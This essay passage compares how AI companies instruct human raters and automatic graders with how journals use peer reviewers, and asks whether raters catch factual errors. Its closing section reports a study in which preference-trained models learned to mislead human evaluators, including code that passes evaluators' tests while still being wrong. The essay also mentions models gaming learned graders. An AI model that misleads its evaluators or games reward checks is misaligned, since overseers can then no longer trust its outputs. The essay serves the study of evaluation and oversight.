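| Type of check | Who does it | Time or cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| COBPeer checklist | Beginner with online training | Up to 30 minutes |
| Guideline review at *Medicina Clínica* | Senior statistician | About 69 minutes |
| ERROR | Paid specialist | Up to 1,500 francs, plus any bonus for errors |
| ProReviewer | Small AI model | Less than 1 cent, 1–2 minutes |
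| GPT-5.5 in Litvak's test | General AI model | $0.30 |
| Skepthical | Several AI models with tools | $2.41, about 24 minutes |
| Refine.ink in Litvak's test | Commercial AI service | About $50 |

At these prices, a journal could easily afford to have an AI system check every submission, but someone would still have to decide which objections are right. GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors in Litvak's ten papers, but it made 512 comments in all, and Litvak did not check whether the others were correct. Some probably identified real faults in the original papers. An editor who spent two minutes on each comment would need about an hour and 40 minutes per paper, longer than the statistician in Barcelona took to read a manuscript and write the review.

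## Are people who rate AI outputs asked to judge or to verify?

Companies that train AI systems mostly ask raters for an overall judgement, but they usually add that accurate answers are better. Judging accuracy is therefore usually part of the job, but many raters are not told to check claims, and in one scheme the researchers told them not to look anything up.

### Ranking answers at OpenAI

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors rated its answers, mostly to requests from customers. For each request, a contractor scored four to nine answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality. They also answered yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it made up information or gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers. OpenAI encouraged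 ties between answers of similar quality and told contractors to skip requests that were very unclear.

A ranking of K answers gives the reward model K(K − 1)/2 comparisons to learn from, or 36 for nine answers. If a contractor misses an error in the answer they ranked first, eight of those comparisons will favour the faulty answer.

OpenAI told contractors rating answers for training to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, it told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, because they were "what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that using this order in training would have raised difficult design questions, such as when the model should refuse a request.

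In the instructions for the final evaluation, OpenAI defined a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. Contractors could still prefer a less truthful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. OpenAI was clearly asking for accuracy, but the instructions printed in the paper don't mention looking things up, and OpenAI hadn't chosen the contractors for their skill at it. It had mainly tested whether they recognised sensitive content and whether their rankings agreed with the researchers'.

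An overall judgement suited much of this work. Nearly half of the requests were for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, which may contain no facts to check. When rating a summary, the contractor could check it against the original on the screen, much as a reviewer can recompute a p-value from a printed table.

### Fact-checking at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for more checking in the same year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers talked with a model on any subject they liked. At each turn they saw two replies, chose the "more helpful and honest" one, and indicated how strongly they preferred it. Anthropic left comparisons with the weakest level of preference out of its training data, so a worker who couldn't decide could in effect abstain.

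In the longer version of the instructions, Anthropic told workers to "use your overall judgment", but also to fact-check the model's reasonable-sounding claims about anything specific. It warned them that the model often made up facts, websites and statistics. In one example, a user asks about flights from Dallas to Atlanta and the model quotes a fare of $317. Anthropic called this a "terrible response" because the model had no way of getting the actual price.

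But Anthropic's researchers write that they "did not expect crowdworkers to fact-check our models significantly". Workers often preferred replies with broken links, which they could have tested by clicking. About 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid by the task and so had a reason to hurry. Anthropic selected its regular workers for the quality of their writing and conversations, not for the accuracy of their choices.

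Richard Smith wanted reviewers at the *BMJ* to detect errors, but it was doubtful whether they knew this. Anthropic, by contrast, told workers to check facts but didn't think they would. Written instructions are therefore only partial evidence of what an organisation relies on people to do.

### Plausible and supported

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to make checking easier by giving raters the evidence. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) introduced GopherCite, a model that backs up its answers to questions with quotations from web pages. Raters saw two answers to the same question and decided whether each was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in conversation, and supported if its quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true.

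If only one answer passed both tests, the raters were supposed to prefer it. Otherwise they could choose by criteria such as helpfulness, brevity or fluent English. They could also declare a tie, say they were unsure or skip the question, and they had to explain each choice in at least seven words. Raters could provide training data only after agreeing with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons.

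DeepMind told these raters not to use Google Search or any other outside tool, and to assume that Wikipedia was always correct when the quotations came from it. If raters happened to know that an answer was false, they were to count it as unsupported, but they did not have to find out whether an answer was false. They were therefore asked to do a limited kind of verification, in which they checked the answer against the quotation but could trust the quotation itself.

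DeepMind's researchers tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models tend to answer with common misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of one version's answers plausible and supported. In a separate task, raters compared the same answers with a list of trusted ones and found only 22% both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for instance, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true, but they seem to have answered the question DeepMind asked, which was about the quotation.

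DeepMind dropped the question about support when it compared GopherCite's answers with ones written by Reddit users. It told raters that "convincing answers are better" and asked them to consider whether an answer convinced them that it was correct. The researchers report that preferences in this test often depended on an answer's structure rather than its content.

DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, was a chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how raters compared four possible replies, two with quoted evidence and two without. They had to say whether each reply was plausible, which DeepMind defined as "reasonable, on topic, could be true". They also had to say whether the evidence supported the reply or, if there was none, whether quotations from the internet could support it. They chose the best reply after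 answering these questions.

When reviewers judge whether a paper is plausible, they decide something very close to "could be true." DeepMind showed raters the evidence beside each reply so that they could assess the reply's accuracy without doing their own research, but the researchers admit that raters often lacked the knowledge to tell whether the evidence supported a statement. Raters could skip tasks without penalty, but DeepMind said this was for their well-being, since some conversations were upsetting.

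Sparrow's raters also had a much narrower task. DeepMind showed them one of 23 rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice, and asked them to try to make the chatbot break it and then say whether it had. When the researchers trained Sparrow only on raters' preferences, people liked its replies more but it broke the rules more often. Adding the ratings for individual rules reduced violations, and raters still clearly preferred Sparrow to the model it was built from. Asking raters about a specific rule evidently revealed faults that asking them to pick a favourite reply did not.

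### Checking every step of a solution

OpenAI came closest to asking for verification when it hired people to label solutions to mathematics problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate, and contain only calculations that were easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Steps that met neither standard were negative.

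It is hard to rate each step of a solution honestly without following the argument. OpenAI gave labellers the correct final answer, partly to help them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld a model solution because it didn't want to bias them towards one method. In the second phase of the project, the task ended at the first step the labeller marked negative. Greenhalgh had also stopped after finding fatal flaws in the *BMJ*'s test paper, but OpenAI designed its task to stop early, and the labeller recorded exactly where the solution went wrong.

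OpenAI could supply the final answers because mathematics problems usually have known answers. For most of the questions people ask a chatbot, a company would have to pay someone to find the answers first.

Researchers can now produce some of these step labels without people. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written solution with a line of code for the proof checker Lean, and labels the step incorrect if Lean rejects the code. A faulty translation can make the label wrong. In one case the mathematics was sound, but the code referred to a known theorem in a form that Lean's library didn't accept, so *LeanPRM* labeled the step incorrect.

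Automatic checking also doesn't settle what should count as an error. The LeanPRM labels mark the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a test of how well systems find errors in solutions, counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid. The LeanPRM researchers think this difference explains most of their verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, though they haven't tested this directly. Mathematics referees also have to decide whether a gap they find matters.

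### What companies tell raters now

AI companies keep most of their current rating instructions confidential, so much of the recent evidence comes from leaks. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, quotes from a guide for hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. The guide describes an excellent response as one that understands what the user wants, provides "helpful and accurate assistance" and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Contractors read the user's message, summarise what they think the user is asking for, and then rate and critique several replies, but none of these stages is a separate check of the facts.

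OpenAI's contractors also aren't allowed to have an AI system do the checking. A second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), reports that contractors on several projects must not use AI in their work, and that some have lost their jobs for it. The ban makes sense if the company is paying for human opinions. The passages Cox quotes prohibit AI translation and the writing assistant Grammarly but don't mention ordinary web searches.

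Contractors rated answers from Google's Gemini model for truthfulness, among other qualities, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*. They could originally skip requests outside their expertise. In late 2024 Google told them to stop doing this, rate the parts they understood, and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* lists two exceptions, for requests missing a lot of information and for harmful content that needed special consent.

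One contractor objected that skipping hard questions had improved accuracy by passing them to people who knew more. Google replied that the ratings didn't directly affect its algorithms. Google can at least tell from the note that the rater was guessing, which it couldn't tell from a preference alone.

Some guidelines do include factual checks. *Project Watt Handshake Ai Extraction*, which appears to be an unofficial copy of instructions for contractors, has raters check whether citations are real and statistics are accurate before scoring anything. Raters then score each reply on six qualities, mostly from 1 to 3, justify each score in a sentence or two, and rank the replies. The copy is on a personal website, so it is weak evidence about the industry.

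The companies' instructions rarely say how long a rater should spend. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems of US data workers. Raters may also choose not to follow the instructions. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst.

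Members of the public receive the least guidance. On LMArena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote, visitors enter a request and see replies from two unnamed models. They can vote for either reply, call it a tie or say that both are bad. They may check the replies for as long as they like, but they don't have to. Visitors choose their own subjects, so a pharmacist can ask about drugs and notice a mistake, while another visitor may ask the same question because they don't know the answer.

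### Rubrics and automatic graders

Experts can do part of the verification in advance by writing a rubric, a list of specific things that a good answer should or should not contain. In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, doctors wrote separate criteria for each of several thousand medical conversations, and an AI model checks each reply against them. The model doesn't need to work out the right treatment, because a doctor has already written it down. As with the reporting checklist that helped beginners find omissions in trials, though, the model may miss a mistake that nobody thought to list.

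AI models increasingly do the grading even without such a list. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tested six models on ten human-labelled datasets and found that the models could sometimes replace the human raters. It also notes that researchers had no standard procedure for deciding when this is justified.

Like a human rater, an AI grader may have little reason to verify facts. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, part of the documentation for Amazon's AI platform, includes a prompt that tells a grader to check only whether a reply follows explicit instructions, such as those about length or style, and not to evaluate factual accuracy. That is reasonable if a developer uses another grader for accuracy, but a high score from this one doesn't show whether the reply is true.

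Developers can also replace the grader with an ordinary program that tests the output. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes between a model that has learned to predict whether a step is right and a program that checks it. An AI system in training may find ways to score well with the first kind of grader without doing the task properly. The paper's own checks are programs that test, for instance, whether each part of a computation has the right types of input and output. Such checks are reliable but narrow. For example, a program that checked only that a drug dose was a number of milligrams would accept a dose of any size.

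None of the leading companies appears to have published how much of its training still depends on human preferences. Training probably relies on them least in mathematics and programming, where a program can often test whether the answer works, and most in advice, explanation and tone. Companies still use human judgement. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Human preferences also influence training indirectly whenever a company trains an automatic grader to imitate them.

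### A wrong dose in a good answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take for a headache. One reply is friendly and well organised, explains how the drug works, and recommends two 500 mg tablets every four hours, up to twelve a day. The other just says to take two 500 mg tablets at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours.

The plain reply is correct. Twelve tablets contain 6 g of paracetamol, and the usual limit for an adult is 4 g a day, because too much can damage the liver. But the mistake is easy to believe, since two tablets every four hours adds up to twelve a day.

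A rater who knows the limit should choose the plain reply under almost any of these schemes. The table shows what would probably happen if the rater doesn't know the limit. Its rows run from overall judgement to verification.

| Scheme | What the rater decides | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Which reply is better | Votes for the friendly reply |
| InstructGPT, training | Which reply is most helpful | Ranks the friendly reply higher |
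| Project Lily | How helpful, accurate and well written each reply is | Favours the friendly reply unless they decide to check |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Which reply is best, with truth and safety usually first | Has good reason to check a medical claim, but no instruction to do so |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Which reply is more helpful and honest, after checking specific claims | Looks up the limit and chooses the plain reply, if they follow the instructions |
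| Sparrow and GopherCite | Whether each reply is plausible and its quotation supports it | Rejects the friendly reply if its quotation gives the correct limit |
| Expert rubric | Whether the reply gives a maximum of eight tablets | Fails the friendly reply |
| Step-by-step labelling | Whether each step is correct, given the right final answer | Marks "up to twelve a day" as wrong |

The last row is an analogy, because OpenAI used that scheme only for mathematics. The order of the middle rows is also debatable. Anthropic's workers could look anywhere for the correct dose, but they could also skip the fact-check and still submit a rating. GopherCite's raters had to use the quotation in front of them, and they couldn't complete the task without deciding whether the evidence was sufficient.

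GopherCite's raters also couldn't have caught the error if the friendly reply had quoted a web page that wrongly allowed twelve tablets. The quotation would have supported the answer, and they weren't allowed to look for a better source. In Sparrow's scheme, a reply with no quotation could still count as plausible, because a limit of twelve tablets could be true.

Real models have given bad medical advice in a confident tone. The Anthropic paper prints its trained model's reply to someone who asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection. The model recommended oregano and clove oil, specified how many drops to apply and how often, and said the mixture should be effective. A kidney infection usually needs antibiotics. The researchers generated 17 replies to each such question and printed the one their preference model ranked in the middle. One example can't show that raters caused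 the mistake, but their choices and the preference model trained on them didn't prevent it.

### How far the comparison with reviewers goes

Schemes like InstructGPT and Project Lily most closely resemble journal review. Their organisers say they want accuracy and ask for an overall assessment, but let each rater decide how much to check. Many journals likewise ask reviewers about the quality of the methods without saying which faults to look for.

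Raters, however, seem to agree with each other more than reviewers do. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If we treat each comparison as a choice between two equally likely options, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is roughly

(0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.46

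for OpenAI and 0.26 for Anthropic. The reviewers in Kravitz's study had a kappa of 0.11. Comparing a few short replies is an easier task than assessing a whole manuscript, so this doesn't make raters better judges. They could also agree because they all like the same friendly but incorrect reply.

Raters had less reason than reviewers to trust what they read. DeepMind told GopherCite's raters that the answers came from an "untrustworthy" model, and Anthropic told its workers that the model often lied. Journals rarely tell reviewers to be suspicious.

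Raters can also often verify a claim more easily than peer reviewers can. The copied patients in the nausea trial were hidden in a spreadsheet, but anyone with an internet connection can find the maximum dose of paracetamol in a minute. If a rater doesn't check, it is more likely because of the instructions, the pay or the time available than a lack of evidence. Claims in specialised fields are harder to verify, and reviewers have the advantage there because editors look for people who know the subject, and a reviewer who doesn't can decline. Google removed much of the option to decline for Gemini's contractors.

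Finally, a reviewer can explain an objection, so the editor can check it. A rater who prefers the plain reply because of the dose usually records the same click as one who likes short answers. Developers can learn the reason only if they ask for it separately, as OpenAI did with its yes-or-no question about harmful advice.

Whether it is fair to blame a rater for missing an error therefore depends on the scheme. A GopherCite rater who accepted an answer because a mistaken web page supported it had done what DeepMind asked. An Anthropic worker who rewarded a dead link without clicking on it had not followed the instructions, even though the researchers expected this to happen. A Gemini contractor who had to rate an answer about an unfamiliar drug, and said in the note that they didn't know the subject, had given Google a good reason to have someone else rate it.

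## Do raters catch more errors when told to look for them?

Raters probably do catch more errors when told to look for them, but people who know they are judging only accuracy still miss many. Nobody seems to have run the ideal experiment, in which two groups of human raters see the same AI answers and only one group has to verify them. Zubeldia's team ran a very similar test on AI reviewers, but the studies of human raters only approximate it.

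A rater who picks the friendly reply with the wrong paracetamol limit may not have checked the dose, or may have checked it without realising that twelve tablets a day is too many. A clearer instruction would help only the rater who hadn't checked.

### The same answers with a different request

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had ChatGPT answer 54 general questions correctly, then rewrite each answer once with a subtle fabrication and once with an obvious one. Each of 419 people saw 18 answers, six of each kind. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

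Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a fabrication as detected if the rating was 1 or 2. The warning raised the detection rate from 25% to 32% for subtle fabrications and from 48% to 57% for obvious ones. It didn't make people more suspicious of correct answers.

These gains are small, but a warning is weaker than an instruction to check. Both groups also had to rate accuracy, so even the people who saw no warning had a reason to think about it. Asking raters to verify answers, instead of only asking which they prefer, might therefore help more than the warning did. People who saw the warning pressed "dislike" more often on fabricated answers but did not press "like" significantly less, so a company that trained on likes alone would have gained little from the warning.

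Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had two groups assess the same 900 texts, mostly AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other looked for ten types of error, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and then gave an overall score.

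The researchers used the second group's error reports to predict the first group's scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, while factual errors had much less effect. In the group that looked for errors first, overall scores were more closely related to almost every type of error. This suggests that checking for errors changes people's overall judgement, and that developers could improve preference ratings by asking raters about errors before they choose.

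But the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the instruction. The people who looked for errors earned twice as much per pair of texts, presumably because the task took longer. The same people also scored the texts, so someone who disliked a text could have scored it lower and reported more errors in it. There is some evidence that this happened. The researchers sometimes showed raters a text that answered a different request, and raters reported more factual errors in these texts, even though the instructions explained that a true statement is still true when it answers the wrong question.

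### Raters who looked and still missed errors

OpenAI's contractors had much more time to look for bugs in computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), some contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and others reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task.

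The contractors were asked for more than a preference, but they still caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews and found three main reasons, in order of importance: people made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the relevant software library, and some bugs were very hard to spot. The contractors may have made fewer comments partly because they stopped early, as some journal reviewers do, but clearer instructions wouldn't have taught them a library they didn't know.

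The human reviews contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the models' reviews. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews produced more complete reviews than people working alone, with fewer false claims than CriticGPT made by itself.

Newer studies also find that people miss errors when checking is the task. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, so a company that collected only those ratings might never learn that an expert had spotted a problem.

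Asking people to find errors can also produce false alarms. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test marked errors in short texts. The researchers checked 108 of the marks and judged 45.3% correct.

### More time, practice and evidence

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether people check facts better with more help (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). Participants used online research to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. These figures measure overall accuracy rather than the share of errors caught, so wrongly rejecting a correct sentence also lowers them.

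In a later round with the same pool of raters, people working without AI help were right 82.7% of the time. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. But raters in the later round also spent nearly five minutes on each sentence, up from about two and a half, and the extra time could explain part of the improvement. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the time available. People with enough time were better at judging whether sources were relevant and trustworthy, but they weren't rating AI answers.

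Jain and colleagues also ran ten versions of the task on the same set of sentences, which the AI fact-checker was unsure about. People were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they could see the web pages and quotations that the fact-checker had found. Everyone could already search the web, so this comparison tested help with finding evidence rather than access to it.

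Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict as well did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. When the AI was right, they were right 86% of the time, but when it was wrong, they did worse than raters without help. The evidence stopped helping in the later round, when raters had more practice.

In these studies, raters missed many errors even though they knew they were supposed to look for them. Raters in ordinary preference schemes probably miss additional errors because nobody has clearly asked them to check, but no one has measured how many.

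### Is "they were only asked for a preference" a defence?

This defence of the rater is reasonable, because someone who prefers the friendly reply about paracetamol and says so has answered the question accurately. But the developer then trains a reward model on that choice. If a good answer has to give the right dose, the developer is using the choice as evidence about the dose, which the rater may not have considered.

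*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for a rating: extending the developer's judgement, providing evidence, and expressing the authority of people entitled to decide how the system behaves. Authority may be the right model for questions of tone, since users can reasonably decide how warm they want a chatbot to be. It doesn't suit factual questions, such as how much paracetamol a liver can tolerate, because the answer doesn't depend on what users want.

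According to the paper, OpenAI's work on InstructGPT mostly followed the extension model, because the contractors were meant to apply the researchers' standards. The researchers wanted accurate answers, so a contractor who ranked an answer with the wrong dose first would have failed to reproduce the researchers' judgement, even if the contractor sincerely preferred that answer.

The defence also assumes that raters would keep their preference if they knew about the error. Most people who like the friendly reply presumably like it partly because they believe it, and would change their minds if told the limit. McAleese and colleagues found some evidence of this in ChatGPT's training data. They ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer again with its comments, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the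 problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without comments, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the comments, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were presumably worse than average. Some contractors may also have accepted a criticism that was wrong. Still, a quarter of the flagged answers lost their top ratings after a closer look, so an uninformed preference can be a poor guide to what the same person would prefer after checking.

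### Do comparisons only need to be right on average?

A developer could reply, using Condorcet's argument about juries, that no single rating has to be reliable because the mistakes in many thousands of comparisons should largely cancel out. Nahar's results give this some support. Participants liked 71% of the correct answers, 52% of those with subtle fabrications and 34% of those with obvious ones, so their likes indicated accuracy to some extent, though less when the fabrication was subtle.

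But mistakes that most raters share don't cancel out, as Muller pointed out about crowds of reviewers. Suppose that a plain, correct reply competes with a confident reply that contains an error. A rater notices the error with probability *d* and then chooses the correct reply. Otherwise, they choose the confident reply with probability *q*. The chance that the rater chooses correctly is

1 − (1 − *d*)*q*.

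The table uses a *d* of 30%, close to the detection rates in the experiments on journal reviewers, and assumes that raters decide independently.

| Chance of picking the confident reply if the rater misses the error | One rater is right | Majority of 101 raters is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 58% | 95% |
| 80% | 44% | 11% |

If raters who miss the error choose at random, averaging across raters works very well, even though each rater misses most errors. If 80% of those who miss it choose the confident but incorrect reply, adding raters makes the result worse, because raters would need to notice more than 37.5% of the errors for the majority to favour the correct reply.

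A developer might not notice this from the raters' overall accuracy. Suppose the error is in the plain reply half the time. With a *q* of 80%, raters choose correctly in 86% of those cases, because the confident reply they favor is also the correct one. Across all comparisons they are right 65% of the time, the same as if they had no bias. But a reward model trained on their choices would still tend to score a confident, wrong reply above a plain, correct one.

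If both replies were equally confident, the same raters would choose the correct one 65% of the time, so training wouldn't favour errors in general. A system would score best by stating the correct answer confidently, but when it can't produce that answer, it would score higher by guessing confidently than by expressing uncertainty.

### Do real raters lean towards confident answers?

Hosking and colleagues tested this by secretly instructing AI models to write in an authoritative or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers, again told to check facts online, looked for errors in the text, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

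| Tone | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative texts contained the most factual errors of the three, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. For every ten texts in which the researchers found a factual error, crowdworkers reported about six when the tone was cautious and one when it was authoritative. The researchers admit that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased. They also didn't record whether crowdworkers looked anything up, so we can't tell whether a confident tone made people less likely to check or less likely to believe what they found.

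Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Better answers may also sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't show a bias. But together with the missed errors, it is good evidence that raters' mistakes don't simply cancel out.

Other work finds that raters' inconsistency can also be one-sided. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed the least consistent raters from existing data, and the majority view on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These raters were judging harm rather than facts.

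Citations can make an answer look reliable without making it accurate. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses people's votes on AI systems that search the web. Voters favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) helped almost as much as ones that supported the claim (0.29). Many voters evidently hadn't checked the links against the answer.

Some groups of raters behave differently. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar study of answers about scientific literature, users preferred relevant citations that supported the text, and were less inclined to favour long answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also finds that people marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. Readers can see such a mismatch without opening any source, so this finding doesn't show that they verified the claims. Still, preferences can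 reflect accuracy quite well when the raters know the subject or the error is easy to see.

### What happens when a model trains on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training an AI with human feedback makes its errors harder to catch. They asked people whether the AI's answers were correct, not whether they liked them, and paid more for correct judgements. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

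The researchers trained models to score well on three substitutes for human approval. Two were reward models, one imitating people's earlier judgements of similar answers and the other imitating votes on LMArena. The third, used for programming, was a check that rewarded a model if its program passed the two simplest tests. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs before and after this training.

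| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, earlier judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, LMArena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were hardly any more accurate than before, but the evaluators found their errors harder to catch. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote for it, whereas afterwards some wrong programs passed all of the student's tests. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, since the evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

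The time limit probably explains many of the misses on the story questions. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, far longer than the three minutes allowed. With the first reward model, people's judgements after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, so asking more people would probably not have helped.

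Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the original paper's training was unrealistic. The reward models for the story questions never saw the story, so they could reward only answers that sounded right. The model in training saw a shortened version that in about 87% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the reward models and the model in training, and also used a newer model, training on LMArena votes raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened story, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

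Wen's team replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. That is partly fair, because real raters often lack the time or knowledge to check an answer. But a reward model that isn't given the story is less able to check answers than a person who can search it for three minutes. The criticism therefore seriously weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes models more misleading.

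The corrected experiment doesn't affect the finding that people approved between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs before this training began, when they had been asked about correctness and paid to get it right. It also fits the simple model above, since training on preferences improved accuracy when the system had the information it needed to be right. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so we don't know how many of the remaining errors people would have caught.
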